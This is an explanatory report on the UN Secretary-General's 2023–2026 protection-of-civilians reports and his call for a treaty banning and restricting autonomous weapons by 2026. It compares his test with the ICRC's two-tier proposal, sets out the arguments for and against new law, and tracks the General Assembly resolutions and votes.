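# The UN Secretary-General's 2023 protection-of-civilians report and the call for an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026

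## What the 2023 report says, and how the treaty call entered later reports

In 2023 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), called on governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would ban some of these weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, and regulate the rest. *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2023), the report Guterres published on 12 May, does not mention autonomous weapons. He made the call two months later in a policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, and repeated it in October jointly with the President of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war. The yearly report on civilians included the proposed treaty from 2024 and the 2026 date from 2025. In May 2026 Guterres was still asking states to adopt the treaty by the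 end of the year.

### Background

The Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, has had the protection of civilians on its agenda since 1999. The Secretary-General submits the yearly report in response to a request that the Council's President made on its behalf in September 2018. It comes out each May and covers the previous calendar year. In its resolutions, the Council also asks for information on medical care in war, hunger, missing persons, people with disabilities, and the infrastructure that civilians need to survive. None of these requests is about new weapons. The Secretary-General has to cover those subjects but has a good deal of freedom over the rest, including the choice of a special theme.

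States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon system, but the term usually describes a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its software compares sensor readings with a stored target profile, such as the heat of an engine or the outline of a tank, and the weapon strikes when the two match. The person who activated it may not know what it will hit, or exactly where and when. Some guns that defend ships against incoming missiles already work this way. The description excludes remotely piloted drones, because a pilot picks the target. It also excludes software that only suggests targets to an officer, though a hurried officer may do little more than approve the suggestions.

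International humanitarian law governs conduct in war. In May 2023, ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric Egger singled out its principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution when she addressed the Council (United Nations, *9327th meeting*, 2023). Distinction requires armed forces to tell civilians from fighters and to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target again or calling off a strike. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as they do to other weapons, but governments disagree about whether they are enough.

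A new treaty could come through two UN-linked routes, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) or the General Assembly. The CCW is a treaty with 128 parties, which can add protocols that ban or restrict a type of weapon, such as the existing ban on lasers designed to blind. Its Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties, discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 UN members has one vote, and a majority can pass a resolution. Such a resolution does not oblige states to give up a weapon, but the Assembly can use it to open treaty negotiations even if a minority objects, and the objectors can then stay out of the treaty.

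### The report of May 2023

Most of the 2023 report's 18 pages describe the wars of 2022. The United Nations counted at least 16,988 civilians killed in 12 conflicts that year, 53 per cent more than in 2021. Ukraine accounted for 7,957 of them, nearly half, and Guterres noted that the real figure was probably higher. The numbers fell in some places, including Yemen, which had a six-month truce and 60 per cent fewer civilian casualties.

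The report's special theme was food and water, five years after a Security Council resolution on hunger in war. Conflict and insecurity were the main cause of acute hunger for about 117 million people in 19 countries and territories. Guterres reported that mines and shells in fields kept farmers off the land, fighters stole livestock, and damage to pumps and power lines cut off water. In Burkina Faso the disruption of 58 water points left more than 830,000 people without safe drinking water.

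The report mainly describes harm from older kinds of weapons. Action on Armed Violence, a research charity, recorded 2,399 incidents involving explosive weapons in populated areas in 2022. They killed or injured 18,163 people, nearly 94 per cent of them civilians. Mines, improvised bombs and leftover munitions caused at least 6,738 civilian casualties in 25 countries and territories. The report mentions technology only in passing, noting that cyberoperations disrupted electricity, internet and transport in Ukraine and that peacekeepers were testing digital tools for early warning.

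The recommendations, all in paragraph 90, follow the same pattern. There are ten, for states and, where appropriate, armed groups. Guterres asked them to:

- ratify the relevant treaties and write them into national law and military manuals (a);
- review their policies on civilian harm and join a political declaration on explosive weapons (b);
- find solutions for people whom war has displaced within their own countries (c);
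- account for detainees, the missing and the dead (d);
- keep aid operations out of politics, and exempt them from sanctions and counter-terrorism measures (e and f);
- carry out the Council's resolutions on hunger and essential infrastructure, and help vulnerable economies (g and h);
- ensure respect for humanitarian law, including by making arms exports conditional on it (i);
- investigate and prosecute war crimes (j).

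Only 90(b) concerns a class of weapons. It refers to a declaration that 83 states endorsed in November 2022, promising to restrict or refrain from the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities where civilian harm is likely. The declaration is a political commitment with no legal force, and the weapons themselves remain lawful. The appeal in 90(a) to ratify "relevant treaties" does not cover an autonomous weapons treaty, because states cannot ratify a treaty that has not been written.

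The report's reasoning also points away from new law. In paragraph 91, in the conclusion, Guterres described a legal framework developed over more than 150 years and tools that were already "well established", but he found that the political will to use them was missing. He was criticizing poor compliance with existing law, and a treaty on a new kind of weapon would have needed a different argument.

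The Council took up the report on 23 May. Neither Guterres nor the two other invited speakers mentioned autonomous weapons, and nor did any of the first twelve states to speak. Albania's representative came closest, accusing Russia of hitting residential areas with missiles and "kamikaze drones", which explode on their target. Many such drones fly to a point that a person has chosen, so the remark was about whom Russia attacked, not about whether a person or a machine chose the target. Guterres also said that a policy brief on a New Agenda for Peace, which would contain the call for a treaty, would follow in the coming weeks. He described it only as a broad approach to peace and security.

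### The later reports

The following year's report, the United Nations' *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2024), marked 25 years of the subject on the Council's agenda. The UN had recorded at least 33,443 civilian deaths in 2023, 72 per cent more than in 2022. Guterres still put compliance with the law first, but he now argued that it would not be enough, because civilians also die in lawful attacks and warring parties interpret the same rules differently. He proposed a wider goal, the "full protection of civilians", which means starting from the harm people suffer and then identifying legal, political or military measures that would reduce it.

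In paragraph 55 of that discussion, Guterres included autonomous weapons among sources of harm that are still developing. He wrote that artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons might increase the risks to civilians, and that this underlined "the need for a legally binding instrument", meaning a treaty or a protocol to one. It would prohibit "autonomous targeting of humans by machines" and weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and it would put clear restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this combination of bans and restrictions the two-tier approach.

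The paragraph gives no date for the treaty, although the 2024 report elsewhere cites *A New Agenda for Peace*, which set the 2026 deadline, in paragraph 9 on fighting in cities and paragraph 11 on cyberoperations. Guterres identified the need for a treaty in two sentences of analysis but did not include it in the six recommendations in paragraph 69. One of those recommendations again asks states to endorse the declaration on explosive weapons.

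The United Nations' *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2025) has a section on new technologies. In paragraph 45, Guterres described reports that armed forces had used AI to select targets "at high speed and in high numbers". He gave two reasons for concern about human oversight. The output of such systems is hard to predict, and people tend to trust what a machine suggests, which is known as automation bias. Paragraph 47 repeats the 2023 appeal by the Secretary-General and the ICRC, including the 2026 date, but in slightly weaker terms. It describes an appeal "to negotiate" an instrument by 2026, while the original appeal was for states to finish one by then. A state could satisfy the literal 2025 wording just by holding talks. But Guterres presented the sentence as a restatement, so the change is probably loose drafting rather than a retreat.

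The same report made a ban a formal recommendation. Paragraph 67(d) asks states and armed groups to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, and requires states to restrict all others so that they comply with international law and are ethically acceptable. The first prohibited kind is again weapons with unpredictable effects. The second is now weapons with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement", whereas the 2024 wording covered weapons that target humans. A machine that attacks tanks does not target humans as such but kills the crew, so it might fall under the 2025 wording but not the 2024 wording. A machine that only wounds people would fall under the 2024 wording but perhaps not the later one. Treaty negotiators would have to settle such differences.

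In the 2025 United Nations report, the call for prohibition in the recommendations (paragraph 67(d)) also omits the treaty and the deadline that appear in the analysis (paragraph 47). A government could fully follow the recommendation by changing its own laws and military rules, without joining any international agreement.

The next report, the United Nations' *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2026), is dated 7 May 2026, less than eight months before the deadline. It has a whole section on battlefield technology. Drone attacks in conflict settings rose by at least 4,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. In Ukraine, short-range drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera had become a leading cause of civilian death and injury. These weapons are mostly under human control, so the figures are weak evidence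 of how much harm autonomous weapons have done, but they do show how fast armies can adopt a cheap new weapon.

Paragraph 60 contains the series' strongest wording on the treaty. Guterres noted that the Group of Governmental Experts had made progress in 2025 in drafting elements of a possible instrument under the CCW. He then called it "paramount" to adopt in 2026 a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and attributed this demand to the 2023 joint appeal. The word "adopting" removes the ambiguity in the previous year's wording.

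The treaty call is missing from the closing part of the 2026 report, where Guterres set out what states should do. In paragraph 73, he asked them to develop, deploy and regulate new technologies in ways that protect civilians, and insisted on human control over the use of force. He did name other weapons instruments, urging states that had left the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions to rejoin them, and again asking for support for the declaration on explosive weapons. The treaty call thus appears in its most urgent form in the body of the report, but the formal request of 2025 for a prohibition is gone.

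### What a recommendation can do

No part of the Secretary-General's report obliges a government to act. Under the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but not the Secretary-General's recommendations. The Council asked for the yearly report, but it does not have to vote on the contents or reply to them, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution that would take a proposal further. In his 2024 report, Guterres wrote that warring parties had left even the Council's own resolutions on civilians, adopted over 25 years, "largely unheeded".

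Recommendations have a softer influence, giving governments agreed-sounding language to quote to one another. In the May 2023 debate, Brazil's foreign minister highlighted the advice on political solutions and on help for vulnerable economies, and the President of Switzerland, who was chairing, pressed other states to sign the declaration on explosive weapons. In September 2024, UN members made a similar commitment on explosive weapons in the Pact for the Future, a broad political agreement. In the 2025 UN report, Guterres welcomed this as "an important alignment" with the declaration. His earlier recommendations may have helped, but the states behind the declaration had also been campaigning for it, and nobody can separate the two effects.

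For autonomous weapons, the Secretary-General called for a treaty, which is harder to achieve than a political promise. States would have to negotiate and adopt a text, and it would bind only those that ratified it.

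## The call for a treaty by 2026 and the dispute over new law

Guterres had been condemning autonomous weapons for almost five years before he set a date for a treaty. In September 2018 he told the General Assembly that the prospect of machines with "the discretion and power to take human life" was "morally repugnant", Xinhua (2018) reported. That November he told a technology conference in Lisbon that international law should ban them (*Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*). In the same speech he warned that treaties often come too late for fast-moving technology, because by the time governments have discussed, approved and ratified a convention, "everything is already very different".

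In March 2019, Guterres did not yet insist on a treaty. In *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*, his message that month to the Group of Governmental Experts, he noted that some governments wanted new law while others preferred political guidelines, and he left them to narrow their differences. He also wrote that he knew of no state or armed force in favour of fully autonomous weapons that can kill. That was probably true, and it may explain why his condemnation changed so little. Governments that build highly automated weapons do not describe them as machines that kill without human involvement, so they could agree with Guterres and keep building them.

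### The 2026 deadline

In paragraph 75 of *A New Agenda for Peace*, the UN's July 2023 policy brief on peace and security, Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons. About 90 states already wanted some legal instrument, according to *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

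On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric made the joint appeal. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they asked world leaders to launch negotiations, without giving a start date, and to "conclude such negotiations by 2026".

Short accounts of the appeal often blur the start of negotiations with their conclusion, which can leave readers thinking that 2026 was the date for starting talks. Even the headline of *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023), from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, mentioned only the launch of negotiations, "as soon as possible". Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the two leaders wanted states to "negotiate" a treaty by 2026, which could mean either step. Guterres was clearer in September 2025, when he told the Security Council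 that he wanted a ban "with a view to concluding a legally binding instrument by next year" (UN News, 2025). His "next year" also made clear that the deadline fell within 2026, whereas "by 2026" could have meant before the year began.

### What the treaty would ban

Both calls follow the two-tier approach, but they draw the line between bans and restrictions in different places.

In the July brief, Guterres proposed to ban lethal systems that "function without human control or oversight" and that nobody can use lawfully under humanitarian law. On a strict reading, a weapon must meet both conditions, and the second makes the ban very narrow because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful. A looser reading treats the second condition as a comment on the first, so the ban covers every system without human control. Guterres seems to have meant something like the looser reading.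 In *Secretary-General's remarks at the launch of the Policy Brief*, he described the treaty as a ban on lethal systems "that function without human control" and left out the second condition.

The ICRC had published its own proposal on 12 May 2021, and it looks at different features of a weapon. The ICRC wanted states to prohibit two kinds:

- autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
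- autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons.

It proposed limits for all other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present. It also wanted a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. One suggested limit would allow only targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are military in almost any circumstances. This would exclude a farm truck carrying soldiers, which is a military objective only by use and stops being one when the soldiers get out.

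The joint appeal expressly adopts the first of the ICRC's prohibitions. Guterres and Spoljaric asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be predicted". They gave control by machine learning as an example, describing it as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This description is loose, because engineers can train a model and then freeze it before anyone uses the weapon, although the model may still respond unexpectedly to an unfamiliar scene.

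The appeal called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" and repeated Guterres's older formula, that international law should prohibit machines with the power to take lives without human involvement. It did not use the wording of the ICRC's second prohibition. The two statements do not cover quite the same weapons, as the wording of the later protection-of-civilians reports also shows. The appeal therefore condemns weapons that autonomously target people, but a lawyer would have trouble deriving an exact rule against them from its text.

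### Three weapons under the two tests

The comparison below applies the July 2023 test and the ICRC's test to three types of weapon. It is this report's own analysis, not a classification by the UN or the ICRC.

| Weapon | July 2023 test | ICRC test |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile-defence gun | Restricted | Restricted |
| Munition that homes in on radars | Restricted on the strict reading, possibly banned on the loose one | Restricted |
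| Drone that picks out people by sensor profile | Depends on supervision and on a disputed point of law | Banned |

The gun tracks fast objects on a collision course with the ship and fires when one matches its profile. Sailors watch it and can stop it, so it has human oversight, and a navy can use it lawfully. It also meets the ICRC's test, because its behaviour is predictable and it targets missiles. It can still kill people, and at a UN (2026) press briefing in Geneva, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, said that such ship defences had caused combatant casualties. But the ICRC's ban covers weapons that target people directly, not every weapon that may kill someone.

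The radar-homing munition circles over an area and dives at a transmitter that matches its stored list. If nobody can recall it after launch, it functions without oversight, but an air force could still lawfully use it against an air-defence radar in an empty desert. The strict July test therefore leaves it in the restricted tier, while the looser version from the launch speech might ban it. Under the ICRC's test, it is a restricted weapon if it reliably distinguishes military radars from civilian ones. It would have to operate briefly, over a small area without civilians, and destroy or disable itself if it found no target.

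The drone searches for the heat and shape of a person holding a rifle. If an operator watches the video feed and can cancel a strike, the drone has some human oversight, so the July ban doesn't cover it. If nobody watches, the strict July test bans the drone only if it has no lawful use. Its maker might cite a fenced border strip with no civilians in it, and a critic would ask what happens when a soldier there tries to surrender. The ICRC's test bans the drone with or without a supervisor, and regardless of any lawful use, because it selects people as targets.

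### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty argue that the existing rules are enough. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* lists India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the states that opposed a treaty or were undecided in 2024. In its submission to Guterres that year, Russia saw no "convincing reasons" for immediate bans or restrictions, or for adapting humanitarian law to these weapons. It argued that faithfully applying the existing rules could address the concerns. In a commentary for the Geneva talks, the United States (2020) reaffirmed earlier working papers, including one on implementing humanitarian law when armed forces use autonomy in weapons.

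The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the main legal argument for a treaty. Humanitarian law places its duties on the people who plan and order an attack. With an autonomous weapon, no person has to act between activation and strike, so the commander has to make the legal judgement at activation, and it must cover every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. A commander can do this for a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature of a particular type of submarine. It is much harder for one that targets the kind of utility truck that both enemy soldiers and fleeing families drive. It is impossible if the software can change after activation, or if a swarm of drones behaves in ways that no single drone would. The ICRC compares the use of such a weapon to "blind firing".

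Russia replied that indiscriminate attacks and attacks without precautions are already illegal. It also pointed to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. Russia accepted that human control matters and listed ways to ensure it, including limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon.

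The list is very close to the ICRC's restrictions. The disagreement is mainly about who decides on the measures, and less about which ones make sense. Russia wanted the forms of control to "remain at the discretion of States", and stressed that Article 36 does not oblige a government to publish its reviews or share information about them. Other governments would have to trust the result without being able to check it. A treaty would give them a common standard, but they could not check much more than they can now unless it included some means of inspection.

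The claim that existing law suffices is strongest against the ICRC's first prohibition. The ICRC holds that a weapon nobody can direct at a specific military target is already unlawful, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would largely spell out an existing rule. The claim is weaker against the rest of the proposal, parts of which would change the law. Existing law allows an army to attack a truck while it carries enemy troops, but the ICRC's proposal would prohibit an autonomous weapon from doing so. Current law also has no separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC argues only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations.

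Supporters also argue that governments interpret the existing rules differently. In their joint appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric gave this as the reason general rules need a specific agreement. One open question is whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out five attacks or one, which affects how a commander weighs civilian harm against military gain. The ICRC also notes that France and Belgium take a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States see it as a request to talk. A programmer writing a rule for recognising surrender would have to choose between these interpretations.

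Russia argued that negotiating rules would be premature because states have no common definition of these weapons. The argument has some merit, because a ban with unclear boundaries is easy to evade. But the definition Russia proposed shows how much depends on the wording. It covers only a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that works without any involvement of an operator. The exception for ordnance would probably exclude the radar-homing munition, and the requirement of full autonomy would exclude any drone with an operator in the loop. Guterres noted in the UN's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) that several governments have also asked to leave out missile defences, because those systems follow fixed rules and have caused no legal controversy for decades. Others thought that negotiators could agree on a definition while writing the treaty.

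The two sides come closest to addressing different questions when they argue about accountability. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that about 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on ethical grounds, including a perceived lack of accountability. Russia answered that responsibility lies with the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use. This principle is sound, and the joint appeal also affirms that states and individuals remain accountable, but guilt can be hard to prove. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who activated a drone in good faith may have had neither when it mistook a bus for a troop carrier. Specific limits in a treaty would help because a prosecutor could show, for example, that the officer left the weapon active for six hours when the treaty allowed two, without having to reconstruct why the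 software chose the bus.

The moral objection applies however well the machines perform. Its supporters hold that a person should decide whether another person dies, and that matching a human being to a sensor profile is wrong even when the match is correct. Russia did not dismiss such considerations, but wrote that the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" cannot be sufficient grounds for a ban on their own. Past bans give Russia's position limited support. Governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal, and they banned lasers designed to blind people but kept those that damage equipment. Both bans were motivated partly by moral revulsion, but also by evidence or expectation of particular injuries.

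The strongest argument against a ban is that it might lead to more civilian deaths. Russia argued that autonomous systems can make fewer errors than human operators, whose mistakes come from their mental or physical state and from their "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". More accurate guidance would then mean fewer accidental strikes on civilians. The working papers that the United States reaffirmed in 2020 include one on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology. Tired or frightened soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person, and a ban would be hard to defend if machines did so less often.

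The ICRC disputed this in its advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), writing that recent high-technology wars had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, since people chose most of the targets in those wars, but Russia gave no casualty figures to support its claim. A stronger reply to Russia is that accuracy does not ensure good judgement. A drone may hit exactly the person it selected, but that person may be a soldier putting down his rifle. Some of the attitudes that Russia counts as sources of error also make human soldiers hesitate in that situation. The precision argument applies mainly to strikes on missiles, radars and vehicles, and the ICRC's proposal would still allow most of those strikes.

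Timing also supports arguments on both sides. The ICRC's best precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had fielded them. The ICRC concedes that this timing made full compliance possible, and that military powers are reluctant to give up weapons before their rivals do. Autonomous weapons that attack objects are already in service, so it is too late to ban them before they are fielded, but it may not be too late for weapons that select people.

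### The renewed appeal of August 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their call on 25 August 2026, when no treaty was close to being agreed. In a new text published by the ICRC, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines choose human targets. Gisel told reporters that day that nobody had confirmed the use of fully autonomous weapons against people, but that developments were moving in that direction. A journalist asked about three civilians in Ukraine allegedly killed by an AI-guided weapon, but the officials present could not comment.

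The request had become more modest. In 2023 the two leaders wanted a treaty finished by 2026, but this time they wrote that negotiations "must begin now" and set no deadline for finishing them. They described the CCW's Review Conference in November, a meeting of the parties held about every five years, as the clearest path to a decision to negotiate. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office, acknowledged at the UN briefing that states had not yet begun to negotiate and that the process was unlikely to be quick.

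They also asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without listing the weapons they wanted to ban. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, a legal news report, said the appeal sought a ban on unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons. Those two categories came from Gisel, who named them at the briefing as the ICRC's position. Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, reported them correctly and quoted a July statement in which Guterres again called it "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life without human control and judgement. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so the November conference was his last chance in office to see the CCW open negotiations.

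## The General Assembly's response

Guterres could only ask for a treaty, whereas the General Assembly can convene negotiations on one. Austria brought the Assembly a first draft resolution on autonomous weapons on 11 October 2023, six days after the joint appeal. By the end of 2025 the Assembly had adopted three resolutions on the subject, and one of its committees approved a fourth in October 2026. All four passed by very large majorities, but none opened negotiations.

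Each resolution is voted on twice. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. All UN members belong to both, so the totals differ mainly because some delegations miss one vote. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that in 2024 Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes in the Assembly vote, raising the total in favour from 161 to 166.

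### The 2023 resolution and the Secretary-General's report

Austria proposed the first resolution with ten other countries, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The Austrian ambassador Kmentt (2026) explained in *Remarks by Ambassador Kmentt at the ASEAN Regional Forum Inter-Sessional Meeting* that the sponsors went to the Assembly because autonomous weapons affect every part of the world, but many countries do not belong to the CCW.

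Resolution 78/241 stressed "the urgent need for the international community to address" the concerns that autonomous weapons raise. In practice, it mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back, and it did not call for negotiations. Computer Weekly reported that the British branch of the campaign against these weapons conceded this but still called the resolution a significant step.

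The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 22 December, 152 states voted in favour in the full Assembly.

The committee also voted on most of the paragraphs separately. The request for a report passed by 150 votes to none, with 16 abstentions. Russia and South Africa both abstained, although South Africa supported the resolution as a whole. Its delegate said that the CCW's parties had already made their views clear and that the report would be expensive.

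Guterres published the report, numbered A/79/88, in August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, some of which wrote jointly, and on 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. Stop Killer Robots counted 47 of the 58 as favouring some kind of prohibition or regulation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). This count is a limited guide to world opinion because well over half of the UN's members sent nothing, and that category covers both a treaty ban and much milder rules.

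In his conclusions, Guterres repeated the call for a treaty by 2026, in nearly the same words as in *A New Agenda for Peace*. He also described the Assembly as "a venue for inclusive discussions", citing its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope", but did not say that it should take over the negotiations. Human Rights Watch argued that it should, because states could meet the deadline only if they moved to a new forum. In its account of the report, the Arms Control Association described a split between governments that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW and those that wanted to pursue a treaty elsewhere, for instance in the Assembly.

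### The New York consultations

The next resolution, 79/62, gave the Assembly a small role of its own by mandating informal consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) described these as a new forum under UN auspices. Every UN member could attend, including those outside the CCW, but the purpose was to exchange views, not to draft a treaty. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* that pressure from militarised states had narrowed the scope.

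The First Committee approved the text on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations reported that the three opponents in the plenary were Belarus, North Korea and Russia, so India was no longer voting against.

Stop Killer Robots urged governments to meet again in New York and to prepare a more ambitious resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026. The resolution they adopted in 2025 provided for neither another meeting in New York nor treaty negotiations in 2026.

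### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

Resolution 80/57 sent the matter back to the CCW in Geneva. Its third operative paragraph calls on the convention's parties "to work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", and adds "with a view to future negotiations". "Elements" are building blocks for an agreement that states have yet to negotiate, and "instrument" leaves open whether it would be binding. The resolution encourages further exchanges among states but doesn't schedule any, and it puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

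In the preamble, the Assembly mentioned Guterres's call for a treaty but left out his deadline. It was "noting" his calls "to commence negotiations", and UN drafters use "noting" to acknowledge a statement without endorsing it. The Assembly thus avoided committing to his deadline of the end of 2026, which was 13 months away. It also noted his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". As a concession to supporters of the technology, it added that new technologies could help to protect civilians better in certain circumstances.

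Austria introduced this draft on behalf of 22 countries, twice as many as in 2023, but the votes in favour did not grow similarly. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, as the UN voting record shows.

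The table gives votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

Support has been high since the first vote and has changed little. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of opponents in the full Assembly rose from three to six, while abstentions fell by half. Some governments may have moved from abstaining to opposing, but both groups are so small that a few absences could account for much of the change.

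In October 2026 the First Committee approved a further resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than the committee's total a year earlier and one fewer than in 2023. The approval is provisional until the full Assembly votes.

Campaigners had not expected the committee to start treaty negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments to declare at the October session that they intended to start negotiating, and to seek the mandate itself at the CCW's Review Conference in November. The October vote did not lead to negotiations, and the November conference left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

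### How the military powers voted

A yes vote on these resolutions commits a government to very little, and several governments voted yes while stating reservations. In 2023 the American delegate was "pleased to support" the draft but said in the same speech that it was not the time to start negotiating a treaty. The United States thought the Secretary-General's report could help the experts in Geneva, but it opposed any parallel process. It preferred the draft articles it had submitted with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom on how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Australia also voted yes and gave much the same reasons. South Korea voted yes but warned against "an arbitrary deadline". The draft set no date for a treaty, so South Korea was probably referring to the call for one by 2026.

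Other governments that voted yes wanted binding rules. Egypt supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons and said that talks in Geneva had made little progress because some states believed they could stay dominant in the technology. Argentina had proposed a binding protocol to the CCW. The 164 yes votes in 2023 therefore included governments that wanted a treaty as soon as possible and others that would have voted against opening talks on one.

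The American position later hardened. In the 2025 session, the United States voted with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia against a separate resolution on military uses of artificial intelligence. According to the United Nations, the resolution passed with 167 votes and convened informal exchanges in Geneva for states to share their views. Having voted against these exchanges, the United States is unlikely to vote for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty, which would cover part of the same subject.

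Russia's delegate told the committee in 2023 that the resolution was meant to undermine the Group of Governmental Experts, and that Russia opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using the weapons. Russia voted no in 2023 and 2024.

The positions of India, China and Israel are less clear. In 2023 India voted against the resolution and cast the only vote against two paragraphs of its preamble, while China and Israel abstained. None of the three voted against the 2024 resolution. Israel opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. These votes do not amount to support for a treaty, and in 2024 the Arms Control Association listed all three countries as opposed or undecided.

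### The dispute over the forum

Much of the argument in the Assembly was about where states should discuss autonomous weapons. More than 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW. These states can be attacked with autonomous weapons, or buy them, without having had a say in the rules. Indonesia voted for the 2023 resolution partly because it would include them in the discussion.

The Assembly's supporters also prefer its majority vote to the CCW's consensus rule. At the August 2024 talks in Geneva, Brazil's delegation said that consensus "should not be an excuse" for delay and that states should explore "all avenues".

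The CCW deals with armed conflict and humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch argued that the Assembly could also consider ethics, human rights law, the spread of autonomous weapons and their effect on regional stability. The wider scope matters when police or border guards use these weapons in peacetime, because human rights law applies then but the laws of war do not.

Some governments see that breadth as a reason to stay away from the Assembly. Russia complained in 2023 of an undue focus on human rights and ethics, and Iran called it inappropriate to bring human rights into the resolution. The committee voted separately on the paragraph that mentioned human rights and kept it by 148 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. India, Russia, Belarus, Mali and North Korea voted against, and China and Israel were among those abstaining. A treaty that covered police use would probably still win a majority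 in the Assembly, but it would give those governments one more reason to refuse to join.

Russia called the Group of Governmental Experts "the only and best forum" because all the states developing the technology take part in it. The United States pointed to the expertise of the military officers, engineers and lawyers who attend. Both feared that a second set of talks would duplicate or weaken the group's work.

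There is little sign that this happened. The Assembly collected views, held one round of informal talks, and then asked the CCW to finish its own draft. Resolution 80/57 praises "substantial progress" that the Group made while the New York consultations were under way. But those consultations were too modest to be a real test. Full negotiations in New York would compete with Geneva for diplomats' time, and a government that disliked the Geneva text could hold out for a better one in New York. Pakistan took a middle position, asking for a new CCW protocol while welcoming the Assembly's resolution as a way to hear from the wider membership.

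The more serious objection is that the main military powers would stay out of a treaty they had voted against. The closest precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. The Assembly convened conferences to negotiate it by consensus, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty has been in force since December 2014.

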